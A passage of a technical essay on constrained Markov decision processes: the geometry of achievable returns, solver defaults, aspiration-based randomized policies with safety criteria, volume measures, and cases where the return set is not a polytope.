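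Finding the right multiplier λ is not enough to achieve the target. For a trial value of λ, a planner can maximize λv₁ − v₂ over all policies and subtract λ/3. The result is −λ/3 for λ ≤ 1 and λ/6 − 1/2 for λ ≥ 1. Its minimum is −1/3, at λ = 1, which matches the smallest possible share of moves. *A Gradient-Aware Search Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that this function is piecewise linear and convex for every finite discounted constrained process, and uses its shape to search for the best multipliers. The best policy is "always stay" below λ = 1 and B above it. At λ = 1 they tie, along with every other policy on the edge AB. A planner that always follows a deterministic stationary policy never spends exactly 1/3 of its time in room 2, however finely it adjusts λ.

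A target in the interior of V loses much of its safety benefit if the agent fully optimizes a linear criterion over the policies that meet the target. Unless the criterion has the same value throughout the target's preimage, counting it as another metric puts the agent's return on the boundary of the achievable set, and the agent will exploit any error in the criterion as far as the target permits.

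### What solvers choose by default

Without a secondary criterion, the policy chosen depends on the algorithm. The simplex algorithm for linear programs moves from vertex to vertex, so it returns a vertex of the preimage. For v₁ = 1/3, that is P or C, depending on details such as the order of the variables. If it is C, the agent makes as many moves as possible, even though that was not a goal.

Interior-point methods approach a solution from inside the polytope. With no objective, a standard version ends near the analytic centre of the preimage, the point that maximizes the sum of log x(s,a). Many solvers then move the result to a vertex, and the choice of vertex is again arbitrary.

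A designer can also maximize the entropy, −Σ x(s,a) log x(s,a). This function is strictly concave, so exactly one point of the preimage maximizes it. The next table compares these rules and the average of all points in the preimage for v₁ = 1/3.

| Point of the preimage | Probability of moving in room 1 | Probability of moving in room 2 | Share of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex P | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
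| Largest entropy | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |
| Analytic centre | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Average of the preimage | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Vertex C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the entropy solution, the agent in either room chooses the action that leads to room 2 with probability 2v₁, or 2/3 for this target. This is a softened version of maximizing time in room 2, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. The implicit weight on the metric is 0 when v₁ = 1/4, where the agent acts uniformly at random, and grows without limit as v₁ approaches 1/2.

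For an interior target, both the entropy solution and the analytic centre lie in the relative interior of X. They therefore avoid extremes in every metric, including those nobody listed, but they also sometimes take harmful actions, such as pressing a switch that floods the house. A vertex uses few actions, but those actions may still be harmful.

### Random choice weighted by safety criteria

Dima and colleagues choose step by step. Their agent carries an aspiration set and works with k + 1 reference policies, whose returns form a simplex inside the achievable set. At each step it does the following:

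1. It picks one candidate action freely from all actions. For each reference policy, it picks another from those that can shift the expected total toward that policy's return.
2. It gives each candidate an aspiration set of its own, by shifting the current one, and shrinking it if necessary, until the agent can achieve it after taking that action.
3. It finds probabilities for the candidates such that the average of their aspiration sets stays inside the current one, and makes the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
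4. It draws an action with these probabilities and carries that action's aspiration set forward.

Suppose an agent should deliver four litres of water in expectation. It freely chooses an action that leads to between six and eight litres, whatever it does afterwards, so the nearest achievable aspiration after that action is six. To bring the expectation down to four, it also needs an action that leads to less than four litres, such as one that leads to at most three. Since 4 = 1/3 · 6 + 2/3 · 3, the agent takes the freely chosen action with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3.

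Shrinking the candidates' aspiration sets allows a higher probability for the free action now but leaves less choice later. One suggested schedule keeps the set's volume proportional to the number of steps remaining, so that the set ends as a single point.

The candidates can come from any rule, and this is where safety criteria enter. If gⱼ(a) is the score of action a on criterion j, with lower scores better, the agent picks a with probability proportional to

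exp(−β Σⱼ αⱼ gⱼ(a)).

The weights αⱼ balance the criteria, and β sets how strongly the weighted score affects the choice of action. With β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and with a very large β the agent almost always takes the one with the best (lowest) score. At β = 2, an action whose score is 1 lower than another's is about seven times as likely to be chosen.

Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing the safety criteria outright, because they want to avoid the unintended consequences of optimization. The duality result supports this advice for criteria that are linear in x. Raising β brings the agent closer to optimizing the criterion, so the protection depends on keeping β moderate. They leave the choice of β to the designer.

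One of their criteria is the *disordering potential* of a state. It measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent malfunctioned or wanted to cause disorder, and it equals the entropy of the future under the policy that maximizes this entropy. Working backwards from the end, it is

H(s) = log Σₐ exp(H(s,a)),

where H(s,a) is the entropy of the next state plus the expected potential there. If the agent has n steps left, each with two actions that lead to different states for certain, the potential is n log 2. In a dead end it is 0, so this criterion favours dead ends. The formula also counts the randomness of the actions themselves, and therefore overstates the unpredictability of the states wherever different actions can lead to the same state.

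Another criterion is deviation from a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this deviation as the expected sum, over the steps, of the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's action probability to the default's. It is convex in x but not linear. If the default chooses uniformly at random, staying close to it means making the agent's actions as random as possible. If the default never touches the flood switch, the divergence is infinite for any policy that might touch it. A good default, if one is available, therefore avoids the main weakness of the entropy solution.

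The criteria are heuristics with practical limits. Some need only quantities the agent already has at each step. Others, such as the variance of the final total, depend on everything the agent will do later, but the basic algorithm only samples one action at a time. Dima and colleagues give a version that computes all the action probabilities, which makes these criteria possible but takes more computation. To use the divergence, the agent has to estimate its own action probability, because it scores the candidates before it knows the mixture. To use criteria based on entropy, an agent that learns from experience would also have to learn the transition probabilities, even if it didn't otherwise need them. Because states repeat in the two rooms, the method would work there only if the state included the step number and the process ended.

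### Volume as a measure of how demanding a target is

One could compare targets by the size of their preimages, since a target that few policies achieve seems more demanding. Size can be measured by volume in X, which Alamdari and colleagues use to rank policies. The fraction of X's volume that a set occupies is the probability that a point drawn uniformly from X lies in the set. Unlike the distance from the boundary of V, this fraction does not depend on the units of the metrics.

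When returns differ between policies, the preimage of an exact target has a lower dimension than X, so its volume in X is zero. Comparing exact targets therefore requires a density. For a single metric, Alamdari and colleagues define the expected return distribution as the distribution of returns when a point is drawn uniformly from X. Its density at a value is proportional to the volume of that value's preimage, measured in the preimage's own dimension. The density rises to a single peak and then falls.

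In the two rooms, the density of v₁ is 12v₁ up to 1/3 and 12 − 24v₁ from there to 1/2. It peaks at 1/3, where the preimage is longest. About 7.8% of the volume lies within 0.01 of v₁ = 1/3, but only 2.4% lies within 0.01 of v₁ = 0.45. When the target is a minimum requirement, the remaining volume is enough to measure what is left. Requiring v₁ ≥ 1/4 leaves 5/8 of X, and requiring v₁ ≥ 0.45 leaves 3%.

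Alamdari and colleagues also use the centroid of X, the average of all its points. By an inequality due to Grünbaum, any half-space that contains the centroid contains at least (D/(D+1))ᴰ of the volume of X, where D is the dimension of X. This fraction is always more than 1/e, or about 37%. So if the centroid policy meets a requirement w·v ≥ c, that requirement leaves more than 1/e of the volume of X, whatever the weights. In the two rooms, the bound is 4/9 and the centroid has the return (5/18, 1/2).

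Computing these volumes exactly is impractical for large processes, but a randomized algorithm can approximate them in polynomial time. In experiments with five warehouses and 243 states, Alamdari and colleagues sampled 500,000 random policies and fitted a smooth curve to each person's returns. The sampling method affects the result. If we uniformly draw the probability of moving in each of the two rooms, instead of drawing a point of X, the share of policies that meet the requirement v₁ ≥ 1/4 falls from 5/8 to 1/2.

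Volume also depends on how the model lists its actions. In a process with one state and two actions, requiring the second action at least half the time leaves half of the volume. If the model lists the second action twice under different names, the same requirement leaves three quarters. Duplicate names change the entropy solution for the same reason, but not V.

A target can leave only a small volume of X and still be easy for a planner to meet. Suppose the agent starts in one of several rooms with equal probability, can never leave, and has to take the second of two actions on at least 80% of its discounted steps. With one room, this requirement leaves 20% of X. With ten rooms, it leaves about 0.03%, because a random point of X is unlikely to have a high average over ten rooms. The planner's task is equally easy in both cases, since the agent can take the second action with probability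 0.8 in every room. Volume is informative when the agent's policy is drawn at random from X, and even a modest requirement then becomes very unlikely to hold as the number of states grows.

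## When the set of achievable returns is not a polytope

The return set V is a polytope because finitely many linear equations and inequalities define X, and every return is linear in x. Both facts depend on the assumptions that the agent sees the state and may randomize, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that one discount factor applies to all metrics. Without these assumptions, V can have a curved edge, extend to infinity or consist of separate points.

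### Metrics with different discount factors

An occupancy measure gives step t a weight proportional to γᵗ, so metrics with different discount factors need different occupancy measures. The plan "move twice, then stay forever" has the same occupancy measure as its stationary counterpart when γ = 1/2. When γ = 3/4, the plan spends 3/16 of its discounted time in room 2, while the stationary policy spends 1/3. A stationary policy can therefore match a plan's expected return on one metric but not on another.

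Main and Randour give an example in which V has infinitely many extreme points. The discount factor is 3/4 for metric 1 and 1/2 for metric 2, and returns are not rescaled by 1−γ. The agent starts in state 0 and can go to state 1, 2 or 3. It can never leave states 1 and 3, but in state 2 it can stay or go to state 3. The agent receives a reward of 1 in metric 2 on every step until it chooses to go to state 3. From that step on, it receives a reward of 1 in metric 1 instead. If the first step leads to state 2 or 3, it also receives a one-time bonus of 1 in metric 1.

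The transitions are deterministic, so each deterministic plan has one possible run. Going to state 1 gives (0, 2), and staying in state 2 forever gives (1, 2). If the agent chooses state 3 after r steps, its return is

(1 + 4 · (3/4)ʳ, 2 − 2 · (1/2)ʳ).

For r = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the returns are (5, 0), (4, 1), (3.25, 1.5) and about (2.69, 1.75). As r grows, the returns approach (1, 2) along a strictly concave curve, so none is a mixture of the others. V is the convex hull of all these returns, and each is an extreme point of V.

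Deterministic stationary policies achieve four of the extreme points: (0, 2), (1, 2), (5, 0) and (4, 1). To achieve any of the others, the agent has to count its steps in state 2, and no finite bound on the count is enough for all of them. Randomizing can't replace counting, because a policy with more than one possible run has a return that averages several points, and an extreme point is never an average of other points.

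The point (1, 2) has a further property that no vertex of a polytope can have. It is not the only maximizer of any weighted sum. Take weights α for metric 1 and β for metric 2. If α ≤ 0, the point (0, 2) does at least as well. If α > 0, then (1, 2) does at least as well as choosing state 3 after r steps only if

β ≥ 2α · (3/2)ʳ.

The right side grows without limit, so no β satisfies this for every r. A planner that uses only weighted sums can get arbitrarily close to (1, 2) but can't single it out. To do that, it would have to maximize metric 2 first and use metric 1 to break ties.

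V is still convex here, since the agent can choose a plan at random at the start. Main and Randour prove that V is closed for a class of payoffs that includes all discounted sums, so a limit of achievable vectors is achievable.

A planner can approximate V by the set of achievable returns from the first T steps. This set is a polytope because the finite-horizon flow equations have separate unknowns for each step, which lets each metric weight the steps with its own discount factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each metric's return is multiplied by 1 − γ, where γ is its discount factor, the omitted steps change that metric by at most γᵀ. For γ = 3/4, 17 steps bring this error below 0.01.

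### Undiscounted totals and cycles

Without discounting, an agent that keeps repeating a cycle can accumulate an infinite total. Suppose that *move* now takes the agent from room 1 out of the house, where the run ends, and that x counts expected steps without discounting. Moving from room 2 still leads to room 1. The flow equations become

x₁ + x₂ = 1 + x₁ + x₄ for room 1, and

x₃ + x₄ = x₃ for room 2.

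These equations give x₂ = 1 and x₄ = 0, while x₁ and x₃ can be any non-negative numbers. Every such value of x₁ is achievable, because an agent that leaves with probability 1/(1 + x₁) at each step stays x₁ times on average before leaving. But a positive x₃ would mean that the agent spends time in a room it never enters. The discounted equations rule this out, because discounting removes part of a cycle's flow at every step, so the flow can stay positive only if new flow enters.

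The remedy is to take the smallest non-negative solution of the flow equations for each stationary policy. Piunovskiy and Zhang recall that this solution gives the expected number of visits to each state under that policy. In the house example, this sets x₃ to 0. The finite occupancy measures then form a half-line whose only vertex is "leave at once". "Always stay" has x₁ = ∞ and x₂ = 0, so it isn't on the half-line.

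The set may also lack part of its boundary. Suppose room 1 has a second door, into room 2. The agent goes through it at most once, with small probability ε, and then stays in room 2 for an average of 1/ε steps. Its expected number of visits to room 2 is ε and its expected time there is 1. As ε shrinks, this pair approaches (0, 1). No policy achieves (0, 1), because an agent that never visits a room spends no time in it.

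Infinite occupancy can arise even if every run ends. Suppose the agent draws n = 0, 1, 2, … with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, stays in room 1 for 2ⁿ steps, and then leaves. Each value of n adds 1/2 to the expected number of stays, so x₁ = ∞, while x₂ = 1 because the agent always leaves. No stationary policy has this occupancy measure, because x₁ is finite if the policy leaves with positive probability at each step, and x₂ = 0 if it never leaves. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that the usual division recovers a correct stationary policy from every finite occupancy measure, and they cite earlier counterexamples for infinite ones.

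Another difficulty is that if a metric has both positive and negative rewards, its total may be +∞ in some runs and −∞ in others. If each happens with positive probability, the expectation is undefined. Main and Randour exclude such metrics from their results. A small positive cost on every step often removes the problem. In one case that Piunovskiy and Zhang discuss, the agent can stop at any step, and one of the costs is at least a fixed δ > 0 on every step before it stops. Never stopping then has infinite total cost, so a planner who minimizes costs can ignore the policies with infinite occupancy.

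### Long-run averages with several recurrent classes

In the original two-room example, "always stay" makes each room its own recurrent class. Let p and q again be the probabilities of moving from room 1 and from room 2. If both are positive, the agent's long-run share of time in room 2 is p/(p + q), and its share of moves is 2pq/(p + q). If p = 0, the agent stays in room 1 forever. If p is positive and q = 0, it eventually moves to room 2 and stays there.

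If all policies are allowed, the agent can achieve every expected return in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1). Stationary policies achieve all of these except the points strictly between (0, 0) and (1, 0) on the bottom side. With p = q = 0.005, the agent's expected return is (1/2, 0.005), close to the midpoint of that side, but at p = q = 0 it jumps to (0, 0).

The set is therefore still a polytope, but stationary policies do not achieve every point in it. In *Achieving target state-action frequencies in multichain average-reward Markov decision processes*, Krass and Vrieze (2002) show how to construct a policy for any feasible target. The policy follows one stationary policy, then switches permanently to another at a random time. They report that the construction takes very little computation.

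In the two rooms, the agent could start with "always move" and switch to "always stay" at step 0 or step 1, with equal probability. It then settles in each room with probability 1/2, which gives the expected return (1/2, 0), but any single run still ends in one room. Under Mannor and Tsitsiklis's schedule of ever longer stays, the agent divides its time equally between the rooms within each run, but it has to keep counting forever.

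Krass and Vrieze also show that a stationary policy is always enough if one first adds certain states and actions to the process. For the two rooms, one could add an action "settle", which leads to a copy of the current room that has no exit. In room 1, the agent settles with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to room 2, where it always settles. The added states record that the agent has already switched, which is all it needs to remember.

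One may also require a stationary policy in the original process. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* proposes linear programs for this case, with constraints on the share of time the agent spends in each state, and proves that their optimal solutions yield stationary policies with guarantees. But no such program can produce the missing side of the triangle, because no stationary policy achieves it.

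### Deterministic policies only

People may not want an agent to randomize. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. If we allow only deterministic stationary policies, the return set consists of at most |A|^|S| separate points. In the discounted two-room example, the points are (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (1/3, 1).

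Deterministic plans with memory achieve more, but they don't fill V either. Let bₜ be 1 if the agent is in room 2 at step t and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1/2, metric 1 is

v₁ = b₀/2 + b₁/4 + b₂/8 + …,

so the sequence of rooms is a binary expansion of v₁. The agent moves at step t exactly when bₜ and bₜ₊₁ differ, so the same digits also determine v₂. A number has at most two binary expansions, which leaves at most two values of v₂ for each v₁. For v₁ = 1/4, the expansions 0.01000… and 0.00111… give v₂ = 3/4 and v₂ = 1/4. No deterministic plan, however complicated, achieves the target (1/4, 1/2), although the uniformly random policy does.

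Finding a deterministic stationary policy that achieves a target return is also computationally hard. Suppose the agent starts in room i with probability pᵢ, can never leave, and has two actions. The only objective is the expected share of time the agent spends taking the second action. Under a deterministic stationary policy, this share is the sum of pᵢ over the rooms where the policy takes that action. To achieve a share of 1/2, the planner must divide the probabilities into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. If randomization is allowed, the agent can easily achieve 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every room to choose its action.

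If γ = 1/2, an agent with memory can solve this example easily by taking the second action at step 0 and never again. But memory doesn't help if the process ends after one step, so the problem is then as hard as before. McMahan credits Feinberg (2000) with the proof that the general task of finding the best deterministic policy under a constraint on expected cost is NP-hard.

McMahan shows that approximate solutions are nevertheless possible in polynomial time. The result covers processes with a fixed number of steps H, deterministic policies that may depend on the history, and one constraint. The planner turns the problem around and looks for the cheapest policy whose expected reward reaches a required level. It works backwards from the last step:

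1. It adds to each state a demand v, the expected reward the agent still has to collect from there.
2. In a state with demand v, it chooses an action and a new demand for every possible next state. The immediate reward plus the average of the new demands must be at least v.
3. It chooses these new demands one next state at a time and keeps track of the average so far. This avoids listing all combinations, of which there are exponentially many.
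4. It rounds demands and partial averages down to multiples of a small number δ, so that only a manageable number of cases remain.

Rounding a demand down never makes it harder to meet, so the resulting policy stays within the budget and loses only some reward. With δ = ε/(H(|S| + 1) + 1), the loss is at most ε. The running time is on the order of H⁷|S|⁵|A|r³/ε³, where r is the largest reward in absolute value. For ten steps, ten states, three actions, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 3 · 10¹⁵ operations, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle more than it provides a practical method. McMahan mentions a variant with a quadratic improvement in running time.

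The result helps with a target for a single metric. If the metric is both the reward and the cost, and the target is the budget, the planner searches for the highest return that does not exceed the target. If some deterministic policy hits the target exactly, the planner finds one that misses it by at most ε. Targets for several metrics need more constraints, and with two constraints, even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.

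### Continuous states and curved return sets

In atomless processes, by contrast, deterministic stationary policies achieve all of V. The proof is in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, and its difficult part is showing that the returns of these policies form a convex set. Feinberg and Piunovskiy first prove that one can change any deterministic policy gradually into any other, passing only through deterministic policies, so that the occupancy measure varies continuously. With one metric, the returns therefore form an interval. They prove convexity for several metrics by induction on the number of metrics.

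V need not be a polytope in this setting. Suppose a meter shows a random number between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and the agent either presses a button or does nothing. The run then ends. Metric 1 is the probability of pressing, and metric 2 is the expected value of a reward that equals the reading if the agent presses and 0 if it doesn't. For a given v₁, the agent gets the most of metric 2 by pressing only at the highest readings and the least by pressing only at the lowest, so

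v₁²/2 ≤ v₂ ≤ v₁ − v₁²/2.

These curves enclose a lens-shaped region with corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1/2), and every point on its boundary is an extreme point. The agent can reach an interior point, such as (1/2, 1/4), by pressing whenever the reading is between 1/4 and 3/4.

The lens has no gaps because of Lyapunov's convexity theorem, a result about measures without atoms. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz used the theorem to prove that randomization is unnecessary in one-step problems of this kind. Feinberg and Piunovskiy show that the theorem is a special case of their result.

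### Partial observation without memory

In a partially observable process, the agent sees an observation that may not identify the state. A memoryless policy must then use the same action probabilities in all states that look alike. Suppose the agent in the two rooms can't tell which room it is in. Its probability of moving must be the same in both, so

x₂/(x₁ + x₂) = x₄/(x₃ + x₄).

Clearing the denominators gives x₂x₃ = x₁x₄, which is quadratic in x. The feasible occupancy measures are the points in the triangle X that satisfy this equation, and they form a curve from A to C.

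Müller and Montúfar's *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* shows that, in general, finding the best memoryless policy is still a linear maximization over the occupancy measure x, but with polynomial constraints in addition to the flow equations. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) bases a solution method on this description. Unlike in a linear program, a local maximum is not guaranteed to be a global one.

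For an agent that moves with probability p in both rooms, the return is

v = (p/(1 + 2p), p).

V is now a curve from (0, 0) to (1/3, 1), and it isn't convex. The midpoint of its endpoints is (1/6, 1/2), but an agent that moves on half of its steps (p = 1/2) gets the return (1/4, 1/2).

The agent may now need to randomize even to maximize a single reward. Let the reward be four times the time in room 2 minus the share of moves. The return is 0 for p = 0 and 1/3 for p = 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1/2 at p = 1/2. An agent that sees the room never needs to randomize to maximize a reward. In this example, it would move in room 1, stay in room 2 and get 3/2.

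Memory restores the triangle in this example because the agent knows that it starts in room 1 and that *move* always works, so it can infer its location from its past actions. If moves sometimes failed without the agent noticing, it could no longer be sure where it was.

### The utility of an average and the average utility

V contains only expected returns, but many people's goals depend on what happens in a single run. Suppose a run counts as a success if the agent spends at least 1/4 of its discounted time in room 2. Three procedures from the discussion of mixtures have the expected return (1/3, 1/3). The initial mixture of A and B succeeds with probability 2/3, the stationary policy succeeds with probability 3/4, and the random choice between moving at step 0 and at step 1 always succeeds. Across all policies with this expected return, the probability of success can be anything from 5/9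 to 1. It is 5/9 if the agent moves at step 0 with probability 5/9 and otherwise moves at step 2.

The expected utility of the return is therefore not a function of the expected return. For a utility function u, maximizing E[u(return)] and maximizing u(E[return]) are different goals. Someone who runs a delivery robot every day and cares about the yearly average may reasonably use the utility of the expected return, and V then contains all the information they need. A patient who will undergo a treatment once cares about the expected utility, which V does not determine. The two goals are always equivalent only if u is linear plus a constant.

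As with nonlinear scalarization functions, adding past rewards to the state restores linearity. If the process ends after T steps and each state records the step number and the total rewards so far, the agent can receive u(total) as an ordinary reward at the end. The expected utility is then one more metric, and V is again a polytope.

How much larger the process becomes depends on the metric. In the two rooms with γ = 1/2, every sequence of rooms gives a different discounted total, so the number of totals to record can double at each step. Without discounting, only the number of steps in room 2 matters, so there are at most t + 1 possible totals after t steps. In Main and Randour's example, a commuter wants to arrive within 40 time units, so it is enough to record the elapsed time up to 40 and, after that, only that the commuter is late. If all travel times are whole numbers, each location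 needs 42 copies, one for each elapsed time from 0 to 40 and one for "late".

### The value function polytope

*The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi et al., 2019) studies a similarly named object that differs from V. The paper considers one reward and records a policy's expected return from every starting state, so each vector has one entry per state. Vectors in V have one entry per metric, with returns computed from a fixed starting distribution. The paper also uses "polytope" more broadly, for any finite union of convex polytopes.

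Suppose that staying in room 2 earns 2, moving out of room 1 costs 1, and nothing else counts. With γ = 1/2 and returns multiplied by 1−γ as before, the four deterministic stationary policies have these values:

| Policy | Return from room 1 | Return from room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 2 |
| Move in room 1, stay in room 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Stay in room 1, move in room 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | −2/3 | −1/3 |

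The values of all stationary policies form two triangles that touch only at (0, 1). The first triangle's other corners are (0, 2) and (1/2, 2), and the second's are (0, 0) and (−2/3, −1/3). Every policy that moves out of room 2 with probability 1/3 has the value (0, 1), whatever it does in room 1, because what it gains by reaching room 2 then cancels what it loses getting there.

This set is not convex, because the midpoint of (1/2, 2) and (0, 0) is (1/4, 1), which lies outside both triangles. A point in V depends on a single occupancy measure, and any average of occupancy measures comes from some stationary policy. A value vector depends on one occupancy measure for each starting room, and the same stationary policy must produce all of them. Averaging the measures separately for each starting room may require different action probabilities in the same room.

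This restriction doesn't apply to an agent that remembers where it started, because it can follow a different policy for each starting room. It can combine any return from −2/3 to 1/2 when it starts in room 1 with any return from −1/3 to 2 when it starts in room 2, so its value vectors fill a rectangle.
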